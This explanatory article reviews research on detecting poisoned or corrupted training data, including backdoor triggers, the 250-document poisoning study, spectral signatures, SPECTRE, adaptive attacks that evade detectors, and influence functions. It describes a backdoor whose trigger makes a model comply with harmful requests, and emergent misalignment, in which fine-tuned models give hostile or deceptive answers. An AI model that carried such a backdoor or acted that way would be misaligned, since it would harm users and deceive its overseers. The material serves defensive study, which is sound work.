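# Can a Model Flag Corrupted Examples in Its Own Training Data?

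## What it means to screen training data, and what counts as normal

A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from examples. An image classifier learns from photographs that people have labelled. A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, learns first from an enormous body of text, much of it from the web (pretraining), and then from a much smaller set of chosen examples that turn it into an assistant (fine-tuning, or post-training). No team of people could read all the pretraining text. Some of it is wrong by accident, and some may be wrong on purpose. A *corrupted example* is a training example that is mislabelled, false or planted, and that pushes the model towards behaviour its trainers do not want. *Poisoning* is deliberate corruption, in which someone adds or alters training examples to change what a model learns.

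*Screening* means scoring training examples by how suspicious they look, then removing, down-weighting or reviewing the suspicious ones. In *self-screening*, the scores come from the model being trained, based on its internals, its judgement or what it has learned to rely on. The model has to process every example anyway, so if it processes corrupted examples differently, trainers get a detector for little extra computation. But to detect the difference, they need a standard of comparison and a source for that standard.

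Training proceeds in small steps. The model makes a prediction for each example in a batch, and the training program computes the *loss*, a number that is high when the prediction is bad. The program then computes the *gradient*, which gives how the loss would change if each of the model's adjustable numbers (its parameters) moved a little. It adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss and goes on to the next batch. While making a prediction, the network also turns the input into long lists of intermediate numbers. Each list is a *representation* of the input, and inputs that the network handles similarly tend to have representations that are close together. A detector can measure an example's loss, gradient or representation. A bad example might have a loss that stays high, a gradient that points against those of most other examples, or a representation unusually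 far from its nearest neighbours.

### Four kinds of corruption

The simplest kind of corrupted example is one with the wrong label, such as a photograph of a cat labelled "dog". Tired annotators mislabel examples by accident, and attackers do it deliberately. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, lists label flipping as a way to reduce a model's overall performance.

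False claims are harder to spot, because a false sentence can have the same form as a true one. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a fluent report of a weather delay in a baseball game between the Kansas City Royals and the Fort Worth Astros, a team that doesn't exist. A claim can also be an opinion that somebody wants a model to repeat. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) added short passages to the training data that favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroen over Renault. When these passages made up 0.1% of the training tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), a model with 1.3 billion parameters preferred the favoured company in 71.5% of test pairs, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. Fine-tuning on clean conversations removed most of the effect.

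A *backdoor* is learned behaviour that appears only when a particular feature, the *trigger*, is in the input. One of the backdoors built in *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) has the trigger "pls". The model refuses a harmful request but complies with the same request when "pls" is added. Ordinary tests miss this because they do not contain the trigger, and the model's accuracy without the trigger can stay unchanged.

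Training data can also shift a model's character. For example, a fine-tuning set might contain answers to programming questions, each with a security hole that the answer does not mention. Models fine-tuned on data like this have gone on to give hostile or deceptive answers about subjects unrelated to programming, even though the examples only demonstrate insecure code. This broad misbehaviour after fine-tuning on narrowly flawed data is called *emergent misalignment*. Such data is hard to screen because the harm comes from what a model generalises from the whole set, and no single example may look alarming.

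A stray wrong label contradicts most of the data around it, so its loss may be high enough to detect. Backdoor examples agree with one another, and a model can fit them very well, so their loss may be low. A detector that finds wrong labels may therefore miss other kinds of corruption.

### Three forms of self-screening

One form of screening uses scores computed from the model's internals, such as the loss, gradient or representation for each example. This doesn't require understanding what an example means, so it could in principle flag a kind of corruption that nobody had thought of. But it could also flag good examples because they are unusual.

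Another form of screening has the model read the data and judge it, as a human reviewer would. The model can then consider what the text means, so one that knows baseball can object to the Fort Worth Astros. Zhang and colleagues tried this on 322 machine-generated documents, many of them with planted errors. Three researchers labeled each document as defective or sound, and their agreement was 0.92 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give. Six language models used the same written criteria, and their agreement with the human labels ranged from 0.16 to 0.57. These results are poor, but they cover only six models and one set of criteria. A more basic worry is that a model judges by what it has learned, so one already trained on the corrupted data may not recognize the corruption.

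In the remaining form of screening, the model learns to discount some of the data as it trains, so that unreliable examples affect it less. The survey of multi-modal models describes defences of this kind, which select the reliable samples during training or weaken the effect of the poisoned ones. This approach is attractive because nobody has to sort the examples into good and bad. However, "reliable" usually means "agrees with the rest of the data", so the model can discount examples that are correct but in the minority.

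### Poisoned data and poisoned models

Finding poisoned data is a different task from finding a poisoned model. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) treats poisoned datasets and poisoned model checkpoints (saved copies of a model) as separate threats to people who build coding agents. Someone who downloads a finished model has its parameters but often none of its training data, and so has no data to screen.

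Hughes and colleagues studied that second position. They built roughly 800 backdoored models and gave the defender the parameters and a behaviour to look for, but no training data or clean model for comparison. The defender also could not be sure a backdoor existed. No method reliably found every backdoor, and methods that used gradients to search for the trigger never found it. A cruder method, which tried about 24,000 random tokens plus the real trigger and ranked them by how often each produced the bad behaviour, did better. The trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack. But the researchers had put the trigger into the pool themselves, and a high rank was not always informative, since in one model 97% of the random tokens also produced the bad behaviour.

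The person who holds the training data is, in theory, better placed to find a backdoor, because in the usual attack the trigger is somewhere in that data. How hard it is to find depends on how much data there is to search.

### The 250-document study

An experiment published in October 2025 undercuts the earlier assumption that the size of a training set offers some protection against poisoning. The reasoning was that if an attacker had to control, say, 0.1% of the training data, poisoning a very large model would take an impractical amount of text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters and were trained on between 6 billion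 and 260 billion tokens. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each training set.

Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and several hundred random tokens. The attack was meant to make a model write gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. The measure of success was *perplexity*, which is high when a model assigns low probability to the tokens of a text. A rise of 50 after the trigger already means visibly degraded text. With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size finished training with a rise of more than 200, but with 100 documents the attack failed.

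The number of poisoned documents determined whether the attack worked, and their share of the training data hardly mattered. The largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, and the attack still worked on them. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the total. The researchers found the same pattern when they fine-tuned a model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

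The result has fairly serious limits. The figure of 250 comes from one easy backdoor in models that had not yet been trained as assistants. Gibberish is a low-stakes behaviour, and Anthropic noted in its account of the study that earlier work had found it harder to implant insecure code or get round a model's safety training. Nobody knows whether the pattern holds in models much larger than 13 billion parameters. Further training on clean data slowly weakened a related backdoor, and the pretraining backdoors did not survive post-training in the researchers' tests, which used fairly small models and a simple form of post-training. Earlier experiments had found that backdoors were more persistent in larger models, but the experimenters had added those backdoors after pretraining.

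Anthropic also argued that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, because the attacker must commit to the poisoned documents before the defender inspects the data. This is true, but it helps only a defender who can find those documents.

### The arithmetic of rare corruption

Suppose a filter has to find those 250 poisoned documents among 260 billion tokens. Assuming, for round numbers, that a document averages 1,000 tokens, there are about 260 million documents. Suppose also that the filter is good, catching 90% of poisoned documents and wrongly flagging only 0.1% of clean ones. It would flag 225 poisoned documents and about 260,000 clean ones, so fewer than one in a thousand flagged documents would be poisoned.

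The share of flags that are right is the filter's *precision*. Write *c* for the share of examples that are corrupted, *t* for the share of corrupted examples that the filter catches, and *f* for its false positive rate, the share of clean examples that it wrongly flags. Then

precision = *tc* / (*tc* + *f*(1 − *c*))

When *c* is tiny, nearly everything depends on how *f* compares with it. The same filter looks superb or hopeless according to the data it meets:

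| Data | Corrupted | Caught | Clean but flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 images, 5% with wrong labels | 2,500 | 2,250 | about 48 | 98% |
| 100,000 clean fine-tuning examples plus 250 poisoned | 250 | 225 | 100 | 69% |
| 260 million pretraining documents | 250 | 225 | about 260,000 | 0.09% |

In the pretraining case, the filter would have to flag fewer than one clean document in a million for even half its flags to be correct. Good results on a small dataset where corruption is common are very weak evidence that it could do this.

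The filter can still be useful, because low precision is much less of a problem for deletion than for review. A trainer who deletes everything it flags loses 0.1% of the data and leaves 25 poisoned documents, far below the 100 that were too few for the poisoning to work. Reviewing the 260,000 flagged documents at a minute each would take one person more than two years of full-time work.

The filter has two weaknesses. First, an attacker who expects it can plant 2,500 documents so that 250 get through. An attacker who studies the filter may do better still by writing documents it does not catch; an attack designed with knowledge of the defence is called an *adaptive attack*. Second, the 0.1% of clean documents that the filter deletes will not be a random sample. Souly and colleagues point out that defences which look for anomalies may raise false alarms because real-world data is full of anomalies.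 Such a filter would probably remove rare dialects and odd notations before it removed more ordinary text.

### Poison Fountain and the trouble with "normal"

Some attempts to feed bad data to AI companies take place outside laboratories. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, January 2026) describes a project whose stated aim on its website is "to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". Poison Fountain offers website owners a stream of faulty material to serve to web crawlers, the programs that collect pages for training data. Much of it is code with logic errors and other bugs, and the service generates a new piece for every request.

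Zhang and colleagues collected 2,000 of Poison Fountain's responses in August 2026 and checked a sample by hand. Of the code samples they checked, 66.5% had at least one defect. They then ran the code through a copy of the public filtering pipeline behind StarCoder2, a language model for programming. The pipeline kept 93.6% of it, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub, the code-hosting site. Of the checked code that the pipeline kept, 65.2% was defective. Filtering barely reduced the defect rate because the pipeline checks the form of code, and 99.7% of Poison Fountain's code is syntactically valid.

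Three public pipelines for web text removed much of Poison Fountain's prose, keeping between 0.1% and 50.8%. But most removals came from a single rule, which requires most words to contain a letter, and that rule removed genuine technical documentation at an even higher rate. The filters removed the text because it was formatted like a manual, not because of its errors.

This evidence does not show that Poison Fountain has harmed a model. Zhang and colleagues found only 14 of its documents in the first six monthly releases of Common Crawl in 2026. Common Crawl is a public web archive that many training sets draw on. They did not train a model on Poison Fountain's output, and their test of the code filter assumes that the code reaches public repositories.

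Graf and colleagues reached a similar view of ordinary filters by simulating text planted in the comment sections of web pages and following it through collection and filtering. Of the pages whose planted comment survived the conversion to plain text, 5.5% passed every filter, compared with 7.2% for pages with their original comments. The filters removed most web pages in either case, and the planted text made no significant difference.

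A simple filter can sometimes catch poisoned text. In *Winter Soldier* (2025), Wassim Bouaziz and colleagues crafted poisoned text without trying to make it inconspicuous, and an off-the-shelf quality classifier rated all of it low quality because it was nothing like ordinary good prose. Poison Fountain's text, however, is more normal than real text by one measure. Zhang and colleagues found that it had a median perplexity of 31, compared with 42 for real text from a curated web dataset, so a filter that discarded surprising documents would start with the real ones.

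Normal could also mean what most of the data looks like, but then an attacker who supplies enough of the data helps define it. Or it could mean resemblance to a *reference set*, a small collection of examples that somebody knows or assumes to be clean, but then somebody has to vouch for the collection. Calling an example abnormal means comparing it with some standard, so a detector is only as good as the standard it uses. Engineers who built artificial immune systems, programs that spot intruders by borrowing the body's distinction between self and non-self, also had to define normal before their detectors could flag anything.

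## Spectral signatures on poisoned CIFAR-10 images

A detector can learn what normal data looks like from the suspect dataset itself, as long as most of that data is clean. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, showed how to do this for backdoors in image classifiers. The defender can use their method without a reference set and without knowing the trigger or the attacker's target class. The method looks for a *spectral signature*, their name for a trace that poisoned examples leave in a network's representations.

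### A backdoor in CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 is a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, such as "bird", "cat" and "truck", with 5,000 training images per class. Tran and colleagues built a backdoor by taking images from one class, say aeroplanes, and adding a small mark, called the trigger, to each. The trigger was a single coloured pixel, an X or an L. They labelled the marked planes as birds and added them to the training set. As few as 250 poisoned images, 5% of the number of real bird images, were enough to create the backdoor.

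The trained networks classified about 90% of triggered test images as the attacker's chosen class. Their accuracy on clean test images was 92–93%, the same as for a network trained without the poison. Like most backdoors, these would not have shown up in a test on clean images.

### The algorithm

The defender first trains a network on the whole dataset, poison included. Then, for each label in turn, the defender:

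1. runs every image with that label through the network and records its representation at a late layer;
2. averages these representations and subtracts the average from each one, so that the cloud of points has its centre at zero;
3. finds the direction in which the cloud spreads out most, which is the *top singular vector*, *v*;
4. gives each image a score, the square of its distance from the centre along that direction;
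5. deletes the images with the highest scores.

The score for image x is ((R(x) − R̄) · *v*)², where R(x) is the image's representation and R̄ is the average representation for its label. Finally, the defender retrains the network from scratch on the remaining images.

The algorithm deletes 1.5ε images from every class, because any class might be the target. Here ε is an upper limit on the number of poisoned images, which the defender has to guess. With ε = 250, the algorithm deletes 375 images per class, or 3,750 in all, and at least 3,500 of them are clean. This precision is very low, but the defender is only deleting images, and CIFAR-10 has plenty of others.

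The idea behind the score is that the images labelled "bird" now form two groups, a large one of real birds and a small one of marked planes. If the groups are far enough apart, the line between them becomes the direction of greatest spread, and the planes lie a long way out along it. Singular values measure the spread in each direction, and Tran and colleagues recorded the three largest with and without the poison:

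| Images with the label | Largest | Next | Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds only | 1,194 | 1,116 | 968 |
| Birds and poisoned planes | 1,613 | 1,207 | 1,130 |
| Cats only | 1,017 | 892 | 878 |
| Cats and poisoned cars | 1,884 | 1,031 | 914 |

In both classes the poison seems to add one large new value at the top and shift the old ones down a place. For example, 1,207 in the row for poisoned birds is close to 1,194, the top value for clean birds.

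Tran and colleagues tried the method directly on the images and found the signal too weak to detect. Photographs of birds vary so much in background, pose and lighting that one changed pixel is hard to detect. Training a network amplifies the signal, because the mark alone is enough to predict the label "bird", even when the image shows a plane. By the late layers, the representations of the poisoned images have moved away from those of the clean ones. Cruder measures still did not separate the two groups properly, since the lengths of the representations overlapped, as did their positions along a random direction.

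Tran and colleagues' main results cover 16 combinations of trigger, target class and amount of poison. In nine of them, one round of deletion removed every poisoned image. In the worst case, 57 of 250 remained. The retrained networks assigned triggered images to the target class about as often as a network trained on clean data did, differing by less than one percentage point in every run. Accuracy on clean images stayed at 92–93%.

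The method did worst on the weakest backdoor, which had worked on only 74% of triggered images. That makes sense if the method relies on the network having learned the trigger well. This weakness is partly reassuring, since a barely learned trigger does less harm.

### How far apart the groups must be

Tran and colleagues also proved a lemma about when the method must succeed. Suppose that the clean representations in a class have mean μ_D and the poisoned ones have mean μ_W, and that neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction. Let ε now stand for the poisoned *share* of the class. If

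‖μ_D − μ_W‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

then some cut-off on the score separates the groups almost completely. Less than a share ε of the clean examples score above it, and less than a share ε of the poisoned examples score below it.

The ε is in the denominator because a small group adds little to the overall variance. Along the line between the two means, the poison adds a variance of ε(1 − ε)‖μ_D − μ_W‖². This must be large enough relative to σ², the variance that the clean data may have in some other direction, or the top singular vector will not point along that line. The rarer the poison is, the further its mean must be from the clean mean to add the same variance.

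With ε at 5%, 6/ε is 120, so the means must lie about 11σ apart. With ε at one in a million, roughly the share of 250 documents in the largest training set that Souly and colleagues used, they must lie about 2,450σ apart. If a representation has 4,096 numbers, a typical clean example is at most about 64σ from the centre. The poison would have to be nearly forty times as far out, where a defender could find it with little or no help from an algorithm.

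The condition is sufficient but not necessary. It is cautious because it covers any two distributions with the stated variances, and Tran and colleagues did not try to find the smallest number that could replace the 6. In their own experiments, the scores separated clearly even though the poisoned classes seem not to meet the condition. If the poisoned classes in the table each contained 500 poisoned images, a rough calculation from the published figures puts the means about 4σ apart for the birds and just under 6σ apart for the cats, while the lemma requires about 8σ.

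So the 2,450σ does not prove that the method fails on very rare poison, but the underlying problem is real. Poison that lies 11σ away and makes up one example in a million adds only about 0.0001σ² to the variance in its direction, which is too little to show up in the top singular vector.

### SPECTRE

Spectral signatures can fail even when poison is much more common than that. In *SPECTRE*, Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) put a one-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10 trucks and labelled them "deer". With 500 poisoned images, spectral signatures removed the backdoor. With 250, the method made almost no difference, although Tran and colleagues had removed most or all of the poison at that level with other triggers and classes. With 125, it raised the trigger's success rate on test images from 63% to 83%, because it deleted clean deer images and kept the poisoned ones.

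The method looks for poisoned examples along the top singular vector, the direction in which the representations vary most. The poisoned trucks and the clean deer overlapped in that direction. The trucks differed from the deer in another direction, where they would have been easy to spot because clean deer vary little along it.

Hayase and colleagues' repair, SPECTRE, first rescales the representations so that the clean examples vary equally in every direction, which statisticians call *whitening*. Once the natural variation is even, a small group of examples off to one side stands out.

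The defender, however, does not know which examples are clean. Whitening with the variation of all the data includes the poison's own contribution, so the rescaling flattens the poison too. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) points out that every direction then has the same variation, and the top singular vector finds the poison only by luck. SPECTRE therefore uses robust statistics, which estimate the mean and variation of the majority so that a small share of bad points cannot shift the estimates far. In the test with 125 poisoned images, the same scoring procedure caught none of them without whitening, 51 with ordinary whitening and 124 with robust whitening. The clean accuracy of the retrained networks stayed at about 93%.

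The robust estimate's guarantee assumes that the clean data follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, and it requires a number of examples that grows with the square of the representation's length. Hayase and colleagues had representations of 4,096 numbers and only 5,000 clean images per class, so they had to compress the representations first. If they kept too few dimensions, they lost the poison's direction, and if they kept too many, the estimate became unreliable. Their automatic method for choosing the number of dimensions came close to the best possible choice in their tests. SPECTRE also identifies the target class automatically, but the defender still has to supply a figure for the amount of poison.

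### Attacks that remove the separation

Both methods assume that poisoned and clean examples with the same label form separate groups inside the network. *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie et al., 2022) named this the *latent separability assumption*. An attacker who knows about it can try to make it false. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj et al., 2023) points out that it is one of several assumptions a backdoor detector might make.

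Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2020), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, had already built an attack that spectral signatures mostly missed. Their poisoned images look like ordinary members of the target class and have the correct label. The attacker changes the pixels slightly so that the network represents each image much like one from another class with the trigger on it. The trigger never appears in the training data. In each of ten tests, Saha and colleagues trained a classifier to tell two classes apart, with 100 poisoned images among 800 clean ones in the target class. On images that carried the trigger, accuracy fell from 99% to 44%, while accuracy on clean images was still 98%.

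Saha and colleagues then ran Tran and colleagues' method, specifying the poisoned class to make detection easier. The method deleted 135 images in each test. In eight of the ten tests, none of the deleted images were poisoned, and in the other two, 55 and 8 were. Deleting 135 of the 900 images at random would have caught 15 poisoned images on average, so in most of the tests the poisoned images scored as more normal than the clean ones. One likely reason is that Saha and colleagues started from a pretrained network and retrained only its last layer. The layers that produced the representations never adjusted to the poison, so training could not amplify it there.

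Qi and colleagues went after the amplification directly, in networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. In their attacks, some of the triggered images keep their correct labels. The trigger alone then no longer determines the label, and the network has to combine it with the rest of the image. The triggers in the training data are also fainter and more varied than the one the attacker uses later. With 150 poisoned images carrying the attacker's label, the results were:

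| Attack | Poison removed by spectral signatures | Poison removed by SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patch | 98% | 100% |
| Adaptive, blended trigger | 13% | 7% |
| Adaptive, patch trigger | 10% | 0% |

SPECTRE had removed at least 96% of the poison in each of six earlier attacks. But when Qi and colleagues used it against the adaptive attacks and retrained the network, the triggers still worked on 69% and 95% of test images. Spectral signatures also deleted 15% of the images from a dataset with no poison in it. The algorithm always deletes its quota of images, even when a class is clean.

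The adaptive attacks have limits. With no defence in place, the blended trigger worked on 77% of test images, compared with 89% for the ordinary version. When Qi and colleagues raised the number of poisoned images to 1,000, the attacks became much easier to detect. Some difference between clean and poisoned representations also remained when they used knowledge of which images were poisoned to draw the best possible boundary. A defender without that knowledge could not find the poison by looking for a separate cluster. *Stronger Separability, Stronger Defense* (2025) accepts that recent attacks easily break the separation between representations, and proposes looking for separation in the influence of each example instead.

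### Code models and the choice of settings

*Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (Le, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on language models that summarise Python functions in one sentence. The poisoned functions contained a trigger, such as a renamed variable or a line of code that does nothing, and their summaries always said the function loads safely from disk. With no defence, every trigger worked every time, even when only 1% of the training data was poisoned.

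Researchers who work on code usually score examples along the top ten singular vectors instead of one, and delete 1.5 times as many examples as were poisoned. Le and colleagues compared these settings with 27 alternatives in nine scenarios, which combined three kinds of trigger with three poisoning rates (1%, 5% and 10%). They judged the usual settings suboptimal in six scenarios, although the attack's success rate differed in only five. Across the six, the best settings lowered that rate by an average of 42 percentage points. In one scenario, with 5% of the data poisoned, the trigger worked 100% of the time after the defence with the usual settings and 4% of the time with the best ones. In another, with 10% poisoned, the trigger still worked 99% of the time with the best settings.

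Le and colleagues picked those settings by retraining the model and trying out the trigger, which a real defender would not have. The best number of directions also depended on the poisoning rate. At 1%, triggers worked 11% of the time on average when the defence used ten or more directions, and 98% of the time when it used three or fewer. At 5% and 10%, fewer directions did slightly better, but the differences were well within the margin of error. The result at 1% fits Hayase and colleagues' explanation, since rare poison adds little to the spread and is unlikely to appear in the top few directions.

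Le and colleagues also tried Qwen2.5-Coder, a newer model with 1.5 billion parameters, with 1% of the data poisoned. Using fifty directions instead of ten halved the success rate of two triggers, from 25% to 12.5% and from 100% to 50%. The simplest trigger, a fixed piece of text, still worked every time.

### Data without classes

The original algorithm compares images that share a label, such as "bird". The text used to pretrain a language model has no such labels, so the defender has to compare all the text together or find another way to group it.

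Pooling the classes makes the poison rarer. In CIFAR-10, 250 poisoned images are nearly 5% of the target class but only 0.5% of the whole training set, so the separation the lemma requires rises from about 11σ to about 35σ. σ is also likely to grow, because the pooled data includes differences between classes, such as birds and trucks. In a web-sized collection of text, the direction of greatest spread would probably separate English from Chinese, or prose from code, rather than clean text from poisoned text.

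The method also worked on a slightly more varied class. When Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into a class called "pets", it left at most six poisoned images in any run. But combining only two kinds of animal is a very mild test of how well the method handles variety.

*Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (Improta, 2025) tests spectral signatures on a harder case, models that turn English descriptions into Python code. The task has no classes, and the attack has no trigger because it replaces secure code with insecure code that does the same job. The method did best with 20% of the data poisoned, but even then it caught only a quarter of the poison, and half of the examples it flagged were clean. With no poison, it flagged about 10% of the data. A program that searches code for known security holes, without using the model's internals, caught 62% of the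 poison at the same poisoning rate, and 80% of its flags were correct. Improta's dataset was small, and the experiment removed the classes and the trigger together, so it cannot show which change made detection worse.

Results are more encouraging for images with captions. In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) studied CLIP, which trains a network to match pictures to their captions without class labels. Poisoning 0.01% of the data is enough to plant a backdoor in such a network. They found that poisoned examples have unusually sparse neighbourhoods, so their detectors compare an example's distance to its near neighbours with those neighbours' distances to their own near neighbours, rather than searching for one direction that divides the whole dataset. An example that is much more isolated than the points around it gets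 a high score.

These detectors were highly accurate and can process a dataset of millions of images in about 15 minutes on four GPUs. They also found an unintentional backdoor in CC3M, a public dataset, that had spread to a popular open-source model. So a detector can work without classes if it has a better way to locate poisoned examples. But Huang and colleagues focused on triggers in images, and text may behave differently.

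The spectral signatures method treats an example as normal if it is close to the bulk of the examples with the same label, measured along the direction in which a network trained on those examples spreads them out most. This standard comes from the suspect data, but the method also needs two outside inputs, the labels that determine which examples are compared and the defender's guess at the amount of poison. The method fails when poisoned examples are too rare to affect the spread, when the clean examples vary more in some other direction, or when an attacker has blended the poisoned examples in with the clean ones. *Stronger Separability, Stronger Defense* replaces an example's position inside the network with an influence score, which estimates the example's effect on what the network learns.

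## Influence functions as a test of individual training examples

An influence score estimates how a model would change if one training example had more or less weight. Deleting the example, retraining the model and comparing the results measures the effect of removing it directly, but this takes too much computation to do for every example in a large dataset. In the 1970s and 1980s, statisticians developed a shortcut for small models called the *influence function*, which needs only one trained model and the training data. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) showed how to use it in modern machine learning.

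### The formula in steps

Suppose training has found the parameters that minimize the average loss over *n* examples. The examples' gradients sum to zero at this minimum, because otherwise a small step would lower the average loss further. If we give one example, z, a small extra weight ε, its gradient, ∇L(z), counts for slightly more. The weighted gradients then no longer sum to zero, and the minimum moves by a small amount Δ.

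The size of Δ depends on how sharply the loss curves. The *Hessian*, H, is a matrix that records how fast the average gradient changes as the parameters move, so after a move of Δ the average gradient is about HΔ. At the new minimum this must cancel the extra pull from z:

HΔ + ε∇L(z) = 0, so Δ = −εH⁻¹∇L(z)

It remains to get from parameters to predictions. When the parameters move by Δ, the loss on a test example z_test changes by about ∇L(z_test)ᵀΔ. (The ᵀ means multiplying two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the results.) Dividing by ε gives the influence of z on z_test:

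−∇L(z_test)ᵀH⁻¹∇L(z)

A positive score means that giving z more weight would raise the test loss, so z harms that prediction, while a negative score means that z helps. Deleting z is the same as setting ε to −1/n, so the formula also predicts the effect of deletion without retraining.

In this formula, ∇L(z) measures how strongly and in which direction the training example pushes the parameters. If the model already predicts an example well, the example's gradient and influence are both close to zero. ∇L(z_test) shows which parameter changes affect the loss on the test example. H⁻¹ accounts for the rest of the training data. It shrinks the influence in directions where the loss curves sharply, because moving the parameters that way would make many other examples fit worse. A single example can push the parameters a long way in a direction that hardly any other example depends on.

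Koh and Liang checked that H⁻¹ matters, using a simple classifier of handwritten 1s and 7s. Many training images of a 7 made the classifier worse at recognising a test image of a 7, but when they left H⁻¹ out of the calculation, all of them appeared to help.

### Influence on a reference set, and self-influence

A defender who has a reference set can average the test gradients over it. A high positive score then means that an example makes the model worse on data that somebody trusts. (Some training methods use a clean set in a similar way to learn a weight for each example.)

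An example can also harm a model without being corrupted. Koh and Liang trained a model on the records of about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital. Of the 24 children in the data, only three had returned. The researchers deleted 20 of the children who had not, so three of the remaining four had returned. The model then made wrong predictions for many other children. For one of these mistakes, each of the four remaining children was 30 to 40 times as influential as any other patient. Koh and Liang could use the scores to find the source of the problem, even though all four records were accurate.

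A clean reference set can also miss a backdoor, because the poisoned examples may have almost no effect on the loss for examples without the trigger. The defender would need test examples that contain the trigger, which is usually what they are trying to find.

*Self-influence* needs no reference set, because the training example serves as its own test example. The score is

∇L(z)ᵀH⁻¹∇L(z)

without the minus sign, so that it is never negative. Divided by n, it estimates how much the loss on an example would rise if the model had not trained on it. A photograph of a cat labelled "cat" has thousands of other cats to support it, so deleting it changes little. A cat labelled "dog" has no such support, and the model can fit it only by memorising it. The same may be true of a correctly labelled cat of a very unusual breed, and self-influence alone cannot tell the two apart.

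### Outliers that hide each other

One of the simplest models has a single parameter, θ, which estimates the mean of some numbers. If the loss on a number x is ½(θ − x)², the gradient is θ − x and the Hessian is 1, so the self-influence of x is (θ − x)².

For the data 1, 1.1, 0.9, 1 and 5, the best θ is the mean, 1.8. The self-influence of the 5 is 3.2², or 10.24, and no other number scores above 0.81, so the outlier is easy to identify. The formula also predicts that deleting the 5 would lower the mean by 3.2/5, or 0.64. The actual drop would be 0.8. The prediction is off because the formula assumes a tiny change to the data, and deleting one number in five is not tiny.

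Now suppose there are two 5s. With the data 1, 1, 1, 5 and 5, the mean is 2.6, each 5 scores 5.76 and each 1 scores 2.56. Each 5 has pulled the mean towards the other, so neither looks as strange as the single 5 did. Statisticians call this *masking*. With a third 5, the scores change places:

| Data | Mean | Self-influence of each 5 | Highest self-influence among the rest | Influence of each 5 on the loss at a trusted value of 1 |
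|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1.1, 0.9, 1, 5 | 1.8 | 10.24 | 0.81 | +2.56 |
| 1, 1, 1, 5, 5 | 2.6 | 5.76 | 2.56 | +3.84 |
| 1, 1, 5, 5, 5 | 3.4 | 2.56 | 5.76 | +3.84 |

Even a reference set of one number helps, as the last column shows. The 5s get a positive score, meaning harmful, in every row, including the one where they are the majority.

In a neural network, poisoned examples can mask each other even when they are far from a majority, because the network can learn a separate rule for them. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, point out that deleting one of several near-copies probably changes nothing, even if the copies matter a lot together. The 250 poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment are effectively near-copies, since they all have the same trigger followed by gibberish. Deleting one would leave 249,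 so even a perfect estimate of its influence would probably be close to zero. The problem is worse when poison has no effect on its own and works only in combination with other data.

### Approximating the Hessian

The Hessian has an entry for every pair of parameters. For a model with a billion parameters, that is 10¹⁸ entries, which makes the matrix far too large to store, let alone invert. The derivation also assumes that training has reached a minimum and that the loss curves upwards in every direction, but neural networks rarely satisfy either condition. The usual fix is *damping*, which adds a small constant to the Hessian's diagonal entries. This makes the Hessian invertible, but the formula then estimates a slightly different quantity.

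Koh and Liang avoided building the matrix by estimating H⁻¹∇L(z_test) in many small steps, using randomly chosen training examples. This is slow for a large network. In *Faithful and Fast Influence Function via Advanced Sampling*, Koh, Lyu and colleagues (2024) found that the estimate can also be unreliable, because different random samples can give very different scores.

Researchers have used EK-FAC on language models with up to 52 billion parameters. It treats each layer separately and assumes that the layer's inputs are independent of the gradients at its outputs, so that two small matrices can replace one huge one. It then corrects the estimate by measuring the curvature along each of the directions those matrices define. This makes the calculation manageable, but it ignores any interaction between layers.

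*DataInf* (Kwon, Wu and colleagues, 2023) takes a different shortcut. Inverting the average of many matrices is hard, but each example's own matrix has a simple inverse, so DataInf averages those inverses instead. This only approximates the inverse of the average. For example, the average of 1 and 3 is 2, whose inverse is 0.5, but the average of their inverses is about 0.67. Kwon and colleagues proved an upper limit on the error, and that limit grows with the square of the number of parameters in a layer. They therefore recommend DataInf for LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that freezes the original model and trains only some small added matrices.

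Pruthi and colleagues' method, TracIn, leaves the Hessian out. Each time training uses an example z, the loss on a test example z′ changes by roughly the product of their gradients times the size of the training step. TracIn adds up these products at several saved checkpoints:

TracIn(z, z′) = Σ ηᵢ ∇L(wᵢ, z) · ∇L(wᵢ, z′)

Here wᵢ denotes the parameters at checkpoint i, and ηᵢ is the step size. A positive score means that z helped. TracIn doesn't assume that training reached a minimum, and it covers the whole course of training, not only the end. But because it omits H⁻¹, it doesn't account for how much changing the parameters would raise the loss on the other examples. The ideal version also assumes that the model trains on one example at a time, which *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) calls unrealistic.

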